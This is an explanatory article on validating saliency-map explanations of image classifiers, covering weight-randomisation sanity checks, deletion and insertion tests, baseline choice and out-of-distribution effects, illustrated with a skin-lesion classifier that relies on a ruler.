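# Validating explanations of image classifiers by deletion and insertion tests

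## What are explanations of image classifiers, and why must they be tested?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each category it has learned to tell apart. Most are neural networks, which consist of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before, using weights learned from example pictures. A network can hold millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified one photograph as a melanoma and the next as a harmless mole. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which try to identify the pixels or recurring visual patterns that led to a particular answer. These explanations can look right when they are wrong, so they need to be tested.

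A picture is a list x of d pixel values, and the classifier is a function S that turns x into C scores, one per class. The raw scores, or logits, can be any real number. The softmax formula, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j), turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, and for one photograph the logits are 1 for benign and 3 for malignant. Softmax converts these to a probability of 0.88 for malignant. If covering part of the photograph lowers that probability to 0.5, the malignant logit could have fallen from 3 to 1, or the benign logit could have risen from 1 to 3. A class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes, so it can fall even when the class's own logit does not. "Class score" can mean either the probability or the logit, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating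 Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, so it matters which one a tester tracks.

Suppose also that the doctors who took the training photographs put a ruler beside the lesions that worried them, but rarely beside the others. A ruler in the photograph then predicts malignancy quite well. The classifier may have learned to use either the lesion or the ruler, and we can't tell which by measuring its accuracy on more photographs from the same clinic.

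One kind of explanation is a saliency map, which scores each pixel or region of an image by how much it mattered to the classifier's answer. Software usually draws it as a heat map over the image. Gradient-based methods use a backward pass through the network to compute how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the class score. Perturbation-based methods cover or alter parts of the image, run the classifier again, and score each part by how much the output changed.

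A map shows where in the picture the model found its evidence, but not what it found there. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) moves from maps to concepts for this reason. A concept is a visual pattern that recurs across images and corresponds to a direction or component in the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass along. For the lesion classifier, a ragged border could be one concept and a row of millimetre ticks another.

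The ticks would be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Classifying a lesion as malignant because the photo contains a ruler is such a rule, and it would fail at a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler.

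### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computes, while its plausibility is how well it matches what a person considers a good reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language models, and it applies to images with little change. If the lesion classifier relies on the ruler, a map that highlights the ragged edge of the mole is plausible but unfaithful. A map that highlights the ruler is faithful, and although a dermatologist would find it absurd, it is more useful because it exposes the classifier's fault.

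Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Shanklin and colleagues give a similar example, in which a clinician consults an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and an unfaithful explanation leads the clinician to rely on the wrong grounds.

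Asking experts whether a map looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. If they already knew how the model reasoned, they would not need the explanation, so they can only judge whether the map is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give a similar warning about studies that test whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

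They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must lose something, and it will always be possible to find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They therefore recommend asking how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input. This is sensible, but nobody can directly observe the reasoning that an explanation should match. Researchers measure proxies for it, each with its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

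One problem is that a heat map can be read in more than one way. A bright ruler could mean that the malignant score depends on the ruler, or that the ruler alone would be enough to produce the score. Shanklin and colleagues show that evaluators use both readings. If the ruler and the ragged border would each be enough to produce the score, covering the ruler changes it little, so the map is wrong on the first reading but right on the second.

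### From a map to a model fit for use

A hospital that looks at a heat map centred on the lesion and concludes that the classifier is safe has passed through four statements, probably without separating them:

1. The explanation is faithful to the model.
2. It shows which features the model uses.
3. Those features are ones that people consider meaningful.
4. The model is therefore fit for use.

Any of these can fail while the ones before it hold. The map may be unfaithful, for example bright on the mole when the score comes from the ruler. Even a faithful map may not show whether the model uses the mole's colour, its outline, or the glare of the camera flash on it, and only the first two would interest a dermatologist. A map also covers only one photograph, and the classifier may use something else on the next. Fel reports that saliency maps were enough for real users to spot biases in simple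 settings but were of little use for understanding the model in complex ones.

Even an explanation that correctly identifies the feature a model uses may not show whether that feature is a valid basis for diagnosis. Reliance on the ruler clearly disqualifies the model. But a texture that no dermatologist recognises might be a shortcut or a real sign of disease that nobody had noticed, and the explanation does not show which.

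A classifier that uses colour and outline, as a textbook would recommend, may still weigh them badly. It may miss melanomas on darker skin or lose accuracy with another hospital's camera. So even when a classifier uses sensible features, somebody has to count its errors on new patients to find out how accurate it is.

Deletion tests remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and track the fall in the class score. Insertion tests restore those pixels to an emptied or blurred image and track the rise. Both provide evidence about whether the map is faithful, but a good result on either is not evidence for or against the other three statements.

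### What happened when researchers scrambled the weights

For several years researchers mostly judged saliency maps by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this could be badly misleading. They reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

The researchers replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, in stages from the output layer towards the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. The largest network, Inception v3, was trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photograph collection and was randomised in 17 stages. Smaller networks were trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). In a second version, the researchers randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They compared the maps before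 and after by eye and with several similarity measures, including rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

| Method | How it produces the map | Map once the weights are random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity of the class score to each pixel | Changes |
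| GradCAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by the gradient of the class score | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the pixel values | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Integrated Gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from an empty image to the real one | Looks similar, but the signs change |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values zeroed on the way back | Hardly changes |
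| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Hardly changes |

Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM produced much the same picture even after scrambling had destroyed what the network had learned. The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient × input are harder to interpret. A viewer could still make out the shape of a bird after several rounds of scrambling, but would miss changes in the plus and minus signs, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. When the rank correlation was calculated with these signs kept, it dropped to about zero almost at once.

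Much of this follows from the arithmetic. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel value gives zero wherever the pixel is zero, whatever the network computes. For a white digit on a black background, the map must therefore take the shape of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels so that they were unrelated to the pictures, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new pictures these networks did no better than chance. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed a lot, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

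The researchers compared the methods that failed to an edge detector, which traces sharp boundaries in an image without any model or training. Its output looks much like some saliency maps. On the lesion photograph, it would trace the outline of the mole and the ticks on the ruler. A dermatologist who knows that a ragged outline is a warning sign could easily mistake this tracing for an explanation of the classifier's diagnosis.

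### Criticism of the scrambling test

Later researchers accepted that a map should depend on the model, but they disputed how much one can conclude from the size of the change.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed the 2018 verdict on Guided Backprop to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so an untrained network and a trained one may both highlight it, which would be correct for the trained one. They built tasks where the correct map was known in advance. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Their evidence consists largely of example maps judged by eye, which is a slight weakness in a paper about testing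 such maps, but it does show that the 2018 verdict depended partly on the choice of images.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the similarity measure, SSIM, which contains a term for how far two patches vary together. If a method returns pure noise, that term is about zero, so SSIM is very low and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, which may explain part of their good results.

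Randomising layers from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the procedure. If those layers do not respond to a patch of plain skin, no random layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should keep that patch dark throughout. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer in such a network, its outputs stayed closely correlated with the old ones, and the map correctly changed very little.

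They then ran a variant of the deletion test, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred copies and tracking the model's output. Guided Backprop and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backward through the network, did clearly better than the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop had done worse than those three in the scrambling test. Several of these researchers had introduced LRP in 2015, so they had a stake in the outcome. They also concede that an image with blurred patches is a partly implausible input, and that altering the patches differently would give different numbers. They advise using scrambling as a pass-or-fail check and never to rank the methods that pass.

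Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), including two of the same researchers, tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of their versions replaces the similarity measure with the relative increase in a map's entropy, roughly how disordered its values are, after randomising the whole network. Guided Backprop now ranked above the plain gradient. All ten methods tested passed the yes-or-no check, which only requires maps to change at least somewhat. In some settings, a map of random numbers outranked GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image. The researchers also scored the reliability of the original test and both repaired versions, and all results fell between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

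The original procedure is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps from a new kind of classifier and treats the low similarity after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. For the lesion classifier, scrambling might change the map completely even if the intact network's map highlighted the mole while its score came from the ruler. Covering the ruler and measuring the change in the intact network's score would reveal this error.

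## How do the deletion and insertion tests work?

If we cover the ruler and rerun the classifier, we test one claim about one object. A saliency map ranks every pixel in the image, so a full check has to go through the whole ranking. The deletion and insertion tests do this in batches of pixels, recording the class score after each batch. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) named the two tests in *RISE* and gave them the form that most of the recent papers discussed below adapt.

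### The procedure

The deletion test needs a classifier, an image, a saliency map and a number N of pixels to remove at each step. It runs as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the class score, h₀.
3. Replace the N highest-ranked pixels that remain with the baseline. Petsiuk and colleagues set them to zero.
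4. Run the classifier on the altered image and record the new score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until none of the original pixels remain.
6. Plot the scores against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the next N highest-ranked pixels at each step until the original is back.

If there are n equal steps and the recorded scores are h₀ to hₙ, the trapezoidal rule gives the area:

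Area = (h₀/2 + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁ + hₙ/2) / n

Shanklin and colleagues make the insertion area easier to interpret by restating it as the mean score over all the images the classifier sees during the test, with the first and last images counting half. A good map has a small deletion area, because the score drops early, and a large insertion area, because the score recovers early.

The pseudocode for the insertion test in Petsiuk and colleagues' supplementary material records the score of the original image as the first point, where the score of the blurred image belongs. This is almost certainly a slip. Code that follows it would add at most 0.005 to the area in a test with 100 steps.

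### A worked example

Suppose a tester cuts the lesion photograph into four patches. Patch A contains the ruler, B the ragged border of the mole, C the rest of the mole, and D plain skin. The classifier gives the whole photograph a 0.90 probability of malignancy. One map ranks the patches A, B, C, D, and another ranks them in reverse order.

| Patches deleted | Score, deleting A, B, C, D | Score, deleting D, C, B, A |
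|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For the first map, the area is (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.025) / 4, or about 0.29. For the second, it is (0.45 + 0.88 + 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.025) / 4, or about 0.68. The first map does better on this test, as it should, because this classifier relies on the ruler.

The insertion test on the first map, using the same baseline, starts with the empty image, which scores 0.05. Restoring A gives the same image as deleting D, C and B did, so it scores 0.55. Restoring B, C and D then gives 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. These are the scores in the right-hand column read from bottom to top, so the area is again 0.68. Whenever the two tests share a baseline, the insertion area of a ranking equals the deletion area of the reversed ranking.

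The two tests still provide different information when run on the same map. Deleting A shows how the classifier performs without the ruler, while inserting A shows how it performs with only the ruler. These match the two readings of a heat map described earlier. Four patches can be visible or hidden in 16 combinations, and the two tests on the first map cover eight of them.

The second test would be unnecessary if each patch added a fixed amount to the score regardless of what else was visible. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the explanation methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. For such a model, if both tests use the same baseline, the two areas for any ranking add up to the score of the full image plus the score of the empty one. In the example, those two scores add up to 0.95 and the two areas add up to 0.97, so the patches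 act almost independently.

Real networks often combine evidence in more complicated ways. Suppose a photograph has only two patches, the ruler and the border, and the model's score is 0.90 if either is present and 0.05 if both are removed. Whichever patch is removed first, the score stays at 0.90 until the second is removed, so every ranking gives a deletion area of 0.69. A large deletion area alone therefore doesn't show whether the map is wrong or the image contained two patches that were each enough for the model's answer.

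### Where the tests came from

The idea is older than RISE. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and checked its maps by "pixel flipping". They used MNIST handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from −1 for white to 1 for black, and flipped a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The score for the correct digit fell quickly when they first flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores, and much more slowly when they started with pixels whose LRP scores were near zero.

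Flipping pixels can add ink as well as remove it. This matters because the blank space on the left of a 3 is evidence that it isn't an 8, and flipping the most important blank pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. But flipping suits images whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Bach and colleagues warned that photographs might need a different mask for each category, since a grey box would hide a flower but not a grey road or a koala's fur.

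Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to photographs. They replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections, repeating the process 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. Their measure was the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which averages the drop in score from the intact image x₀ to each altered image x₁ to x_L:

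AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σₖ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], for k from 0 to L, averaged over all images

The AOPC is essentially the deletion area inverted, so larger values are better. In the lesion example, the ranking A, B, C, D has an AOPC of 0.57 and the reverse ranking has 0.26. If the test stops early, the AOPC reflects only how well a map identifies the most important regions, whereas a full deletion test also includes the many later steps in which most of the picture is already gone.

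Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned deletion from a test into a way of producing explanations. They searched for a mask m, with a value of 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where it goes, that would lower the class score while removing as little as possible:

minimise λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(image after masking)

The first term penalises the amount deleted, the second is the score for class c, and λ sets the balance between them. They called this the deletion game. In the matching "preservation game", they searched for the smallest region that keeps the score high. The two games address much the same questions as the deletion and insertion tests, and Petsiuk and colleagues cite this work as the motivation for their metrics.

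A plain search often found masks that fooled the network instead of explaining its decision. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognised the cup even though the mask had not deleted it. Fong and Vedaldi made the masks coarser and smoother and shifted them slightly at random during the search, so that a solution could not depend on exact pixel patterns.

They also showed that when two maps disagree, editing the image directly can help determine which is right. For a photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box there raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850, whereas blurring a box based on their own mask lowered it substantially. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", their mask covered the spoon, and hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar of sauce. They suggested that the training pictures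 for that class contained more spoons than jars, and looking through some of the pictures seemed to confirm this.

### RISE and its scores

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, a method for producing saliency maps. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the class score each time. The importance of a pixel is roughly the average score over the versions in which it was visible:

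Importance of pixel λ ≈ (1 / (K · E[M])) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Here K is the number of masks, I ⊙ Mᵢ is the image dimmed by mask i, Mᵢ(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ in that image, and E[M] is the average visibility. Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask by smoothly enlarging a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, because hiding pixels independently can cause erratic changes in the score.

"RISE: Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation of Black-box Models" compares RISE with other methods using a different baseline for each test. The deletion test sets pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The insertion test starts from a blurred image, because restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp-edged shapes, and a classifier might mistake an oval one for a balloon. Blur also gave every method a higher insertion score.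 Because the two baselines differ, a ranking's deletion score no longer has to equal the insertion score of the reversed ranking.

They reported these averages on the ImageNet validation images for two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16:

| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window (hides one square at a time) | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
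| LIME (fits a linear model to the scores of altered images) | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE came first in every column, although its lead over LIME in deletion on VGG16 was only 0.003. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Petsiuk and colleagues had helped to develop the method that won on their own test, as had Samek and colleagues, who found that LRP did best. RISE also builds its maps by dimming parts of the image to zero, much as the deletion test does.

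Petsiuk and colleagues wrote that ResNet50 had better values, as one would expect from the more accurate network, but this is true only of insertion. Every method has a lower, and therefore better, deletion area on VGG16. One likely reason is that a more confident network starts from a higher score, which raises both areas. Raw areas are therefore a poor way to compare explanations of different models.

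### Choices that change the result

Someone running these tests has to make several decisions besides the baseline. One is the step size, the number of pixels to change before each run of the classifier. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take more than 50,000 runs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) used steps of 1 per cent, or 502 pixels, for images of this size, which takes about 100 runs. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) replaced 1.8 per cent of the pixels at a time.

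Larger steps take less computation but lose information. If the tester deletes two patches at a time from the lesion photograph, in the order A, B, C, D, the scores are 0.90, 0.20 and 0.05 and the area rises from 0.29 to 0.34. A map that ranked the border above the ruler would get the same result.

Equal steps also work badly when the evidence covers very little of the image. Danese and colleagues tested photographs of factory products with small defects. In one collection, a random map put only about 2 per cent of its weight on the defect, which suggests that defects covered about that much of the image. Deletion guided by a good map would remove the whole defect within two or three steps of 1 per cent, leaving little of the curve to distinguish that map from a slightly worse one. For these larger images, the researchers spaced the steps logarithmically, so that they remove very little at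 first and progressively more later.

The tester must also decide whether to remove single pixels or whole regions, and should make the same choice for every method. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* (2024) applied pixel flipping to 70 chest X-rays, setting single pixels to zero for GradCAM but whole segments for LIME. Each step therefore removed far more of the image for LIME than for GradCAM. Unless the horizontal axis accounts for this difference in step size, a steeper curve for LIME may only reflect its larger steps.

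Turning a map into a ranking can require further choices. For colour images, which have three values per pixel, *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) ranks each pixel by the largest of its three scores, ignoring sign. A pixel that counts strongly against the class then ranks near the top, and deleting it may raise the class score. Some methods also give many regions the same value, often zero, which leaves their order undefined. Danese and colleagues add a second estimate to their own maps to break such ties.

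The tests can track either the probability of a class or its logit. Petsiuk and colleagues track the probability, which can hide large changes in the evidence. If the malignant logit is 6 points above the benign one, the probability of malignancy is 0.998. Deleting enough evidence to halve that difference only reduces the probability to 0.95. The logit would show the change, but logits have no fixed range, so the areas under their curves are hard to compare between images. Bach and colleagues showed both outputs for their example digits. Martino and Tschiatschek explain the logit but run the tests on the probability, so a map could explain the logit accurately and still do poorly on the tests.

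Martino and Tschiatschek also rescale the probability so that the original image scores 1 and the fully blurred image scores 0:

rescaled score = (p − p_blurred) / (p_original − p_blurred), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Rescaling with the empty image as the baseline changes the two deletion areas in the lesion example from 0.29 and 0.68 to 0.29 and 0.74. Rescaling removes differences in starting confidence, but it magnifies noise when the original and blurred images have nearly the same score. They use the same blurred image for both tests, and they tuned their method partly on the two tests' scores, using some of the images they later reported results on.

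### Better than random, and by how much?

An area has no absolute meaning, so it is most useful to compare it with the area for a random ranking of the same image's pixels. In 2015, Samek and colleagues found that the gradient map did worse than a random order on SUN397, one of their three image collections. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and they suggested that its gradients were unreliable on unfamiliar images.

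Comparison with a random map is still informative. On one set of industrial images, Danese and colleagues report that LIME scored worse than a random map on the deletion test (1.130 against 0.927, where lower is better). They also include a map that favours the centre of the image, a sensible control because photographers tend to put the subject there. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) plots the curve for each map beside the curve for a random order. Its test removes or restores only the ink on a white page, so no steps in the random order are spent on blank paper.

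A difference between two methods' scores also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. The standard deviations that Petsiuk and colleagues gave for RISE came from three runs and reflect the randomness of its masks, not the variation between images. Recent papers give better estimates. For example, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which uses a grey baseline for both tests, compares methods on the same images and corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons. Its method scored 8.07 points higher on insertion than a rival, iGOS++, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 6.53 to 9.56.

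Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the tests have so many settings. Zhang and colleagues report an insertion score of 35.49 per cent for RISE with a ResNet-50 network, about half the 72.67 per cent in the original 2018 paper. The drop is almost no evidence about RISE itself, because they used a different step size and 500 pictures from collections of birds and dogs, and the 35.49 per cent is for birds only. In their comparison, GradCAM scored slightly higher than RISE on insertion, the reverse of the 2018 result.

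### The case for the tests

The main alternative in 2018 was to compare a map with a box or outline a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that this measures agreement with people. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower because the road is outside the box. Bach and colleagues had rejected object outlines for a similar reason, since the blank pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8 lie outside the digit.

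Deletion and insertion tests need no such annotation, which saves work and makes them usable where nobody knows in advance what the right explanation is.

The tests also need only the model's output, so they work on networks of any design and on systems whose owners keep the weights private. The output can be something other than a class score. The handwriting paper, for example, tracks the similarity the network computes between an altered page and the original. The tests work on maps made by any method, so a tester can compare gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on the same images.

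Perhaps the strongest argument for these tests is that they query the model whose answer needs explaining. Deletion and insertion change the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the score, which the scrambling test never does. Petsiuk and colleagues call their metrics causal for this reason, and also "objective (free from human bias)". Calling them objective goes too far, given how many settings a person has to choose. "Causal" is fair, with the caveat that each deletion also puts new pixel values where the old ones were, so a fall in the malignant score could come from the loss of the ruler or from the black rectangle that replaced it.

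## Does the score measure missing information or an unfamiliar image?

A photograph with a black rectangle in place of the ruler is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. The classifier's output may therefore be arbitrary, and a fall in the malignant score may have little to do with the ruler.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the fall in a classifier's accuracy after pixels are deleted can greatly overstate how much information was lost. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68 per cent of the intact photographs correctly got only 0.5 per cent of the altered ones right. When they trained a new network of the same design on photographs altered in the same way,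 it got 63.53 per cent right. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, but the original network couldn't use it. The unfamiliarity of the altered images may not explain the whole fall, since the original network may have relied on fine textures that scattered gaps destroy.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels, and a ResNet-50 began to classify the pictures as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. It classified a flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. These are reasonable answers for a picture covered in black squares, and they suggest that the network was classifying the pattern of the gaps. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, most of its answers were unrelated to the original object. Its answers also changed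 quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant squares first. The researchers call this effect missingness bias.

They then ran a variant of the deletion test, removing the highest-ranked squares and counting how often the network changed its answer. On ResNet-50, removing squares ranked by LIME maps changed the answers no faster than removing squares ranked by random maps. This could mean that the test cannot distinguish good maps from bad ones, or that the LIME maps were bad because LIME also works by masking parts of the image. LIME maps made with eight different mask colours agreed with one another hardly better than random maps would, so both explanations are probably true.

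An image can become unfamiliar to a network when less than half of it has been deleted. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) plotted a network's internal representations of bird photographs at various stages of the deletion and insertion tests, alongside those of 500 intact photographs. With 40 per cent of the image masked, the altered photographs already lay well away from the intact ones. Blurred photographs also lay outside the group of intact ones, though not as far. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, so its distances are only a rough guide.

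### The best map depends on the baseline

A neutral baseline would solve much of this, but "neutral" is hard to define even for a model that takes only two pixels as input. Suppose the model's score is 2x₁ + x₂, which equals 1.3 for the image (0.2, 0.9). The table shows the results for two baselines.

| Baseline | Fall from replacing pixel 1 | Fall from replacing pixel 2 | Deletion area, pixel 1 first | Deletion area, pixel 2 first |
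|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.525 |
| (0.1, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.125 | 1.175 |

The better map ranks pixel 2 first when the baseline is zeros and pixel 1 first when it is (0.1, 0.8). The model and the image are the same in both rows.

Replacing pixel i with a baseline value bᵢ lowers a linear score by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the pixel's weight. Removing pixels in descending order of this quantity gives the smallest deletion area. With a baseline of zero, the quantity is wᵢxᵢ, and *Back to the Baseline* proves that gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the pixels of a linear model in this order. An explanation method therefore has an advantage when the test removes pixels the same way the method does.

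A linear model applies the same formula to every input, so unfamiliar images play no part in this example. Baseline dependence is therefore a separate problem, and it would remain even if every altered image stayed in distribution. Each order is correct for its own comparison, since one baseline is used to measure what would change if a pixel were black and another to measure what would change if it were slightly darker.

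The paper's proposition about noise contains a sign error. In this version of the test, the tester adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel. According to the proposition, the plain gradient, which ranks the pixels by wᵢ, then gives the smallest deletion area. But the random numbers average 0.5, so altering pixel i raises the score by 0.5wᵢ on average. In the two-pixel model, altering pixel 1 raises the score from 1.3 to 2.3 on average, while altering pixel 2 raises it only to 1.8. Altering pixel 2 first therefore gives the smallest area, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. The proposition would hold if the tester subtracted the noise, and every order would tie if the noise averaged zero. The paper's wider argument still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when noise is added, but also depends on the pixel values when deleted pixels are set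 to zero.

Real networks show the same instability. The researchers computed deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 baselines, including zeros, a random colour, the mean colour, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequency components. The ranking of the methods changed considerably between baselines, so someone could look for a baseline that favoured their preferred method. Deletion rankings were just as unstable on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network.

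Insertion rankings on the ResNet50 looked much steadier. To find out why, the researchers measured each image's unfamiliarity as the distance between the network's internal representation of it and that of the nearest training image. About 80 per cent of the area under the insertion curve came from images that were strongly out of distribution. In the deletion test, 80 per cent of the area came from a few early steps, when the images were still mostly familiar.

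Some of this contrast is built into the tests. In insertion, a good map raises the score while most of the image is still baseline, and every later step adds to the area under the curve. In deletion, a good map lowers the score early, so the later, stranger images add little to the area. The figure of 80 per cent also does not apply to the difference between two maps, which may arise at other steps.

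The researchers think the rankings are steady because insertion starts from a very strange image and, whatever the baseline, favours the map that makes the image familiar to the network in the fewest steps. That is plausible, but the rankings would also be steady if some methods really were better, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Insertion rankings depended more on the baseline with the vision transformer than with the ResNet50.

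### A baseline made for each model

*Back to the Baseline* proposes that a baseline should remove information while keeping the image in distribution. The researchers measured the information removed by how far the network's logits fell. None of the usual baselines met both criteria. Those that removed more information also made the images more unfamiliar.

Several of the usual baselines also turned out to carry information. When the researchers filled an entire image with one of them and gave it to the network, the network often classified it with high confidence. People see a grey or black square as hiding part of the picture, but there is no reason to expect a network to process it that way.

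They therefore generated a baseline for each model. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations in the network's penultimate layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final scores come only from the last layer's fixed bias terms. To keep the image roughly natural, the search holds the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and changes only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. The resulting images look very different across networks.

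This baseline gave a better trade-off between the two aims than the usual baselines, but it has several limits. The optimiser may not find the best image, as the researchers acknowledge. Their measure of unfamiliarity also favours the new baseline by construction. If an image's activations are all zero, its distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the size of the smallest activation vector in the training set, even if the image looks like nothing in that set. And even if the network doesn't respond to the whole image, it may respond to the edges where a strip of it, pasted over the ruler, meets the skin. The better trade-off is useful, but it isn't evidence that the new ranking of saliency methods is right.

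### Adjusting the score

Another approach keeps the usual baselines but changes how the score is calculated. According to *Back to the Baseline*, Blücher and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of six methods varied with the baseline, and they proposed the symmetric relevance gain to reduce this variation. The tester deletes the pixels twice, first starting with the least important and then starting with the most important, and subtracts the second area from the first. If the baseline is the same throughout, the result equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. For the lesion map that ranks the ruler first, it is 0.68 − 0.29, or 0.39.

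Subtracting one curve from the other helps with unfamiliar images. If unfamiliarity lowers the score by an amount that depends only on how many pixels are missing, it lowers both curves equally and cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the amount depends on which pixels are missing, for example because one order leaves a single hole and the other leaves scattered dots.

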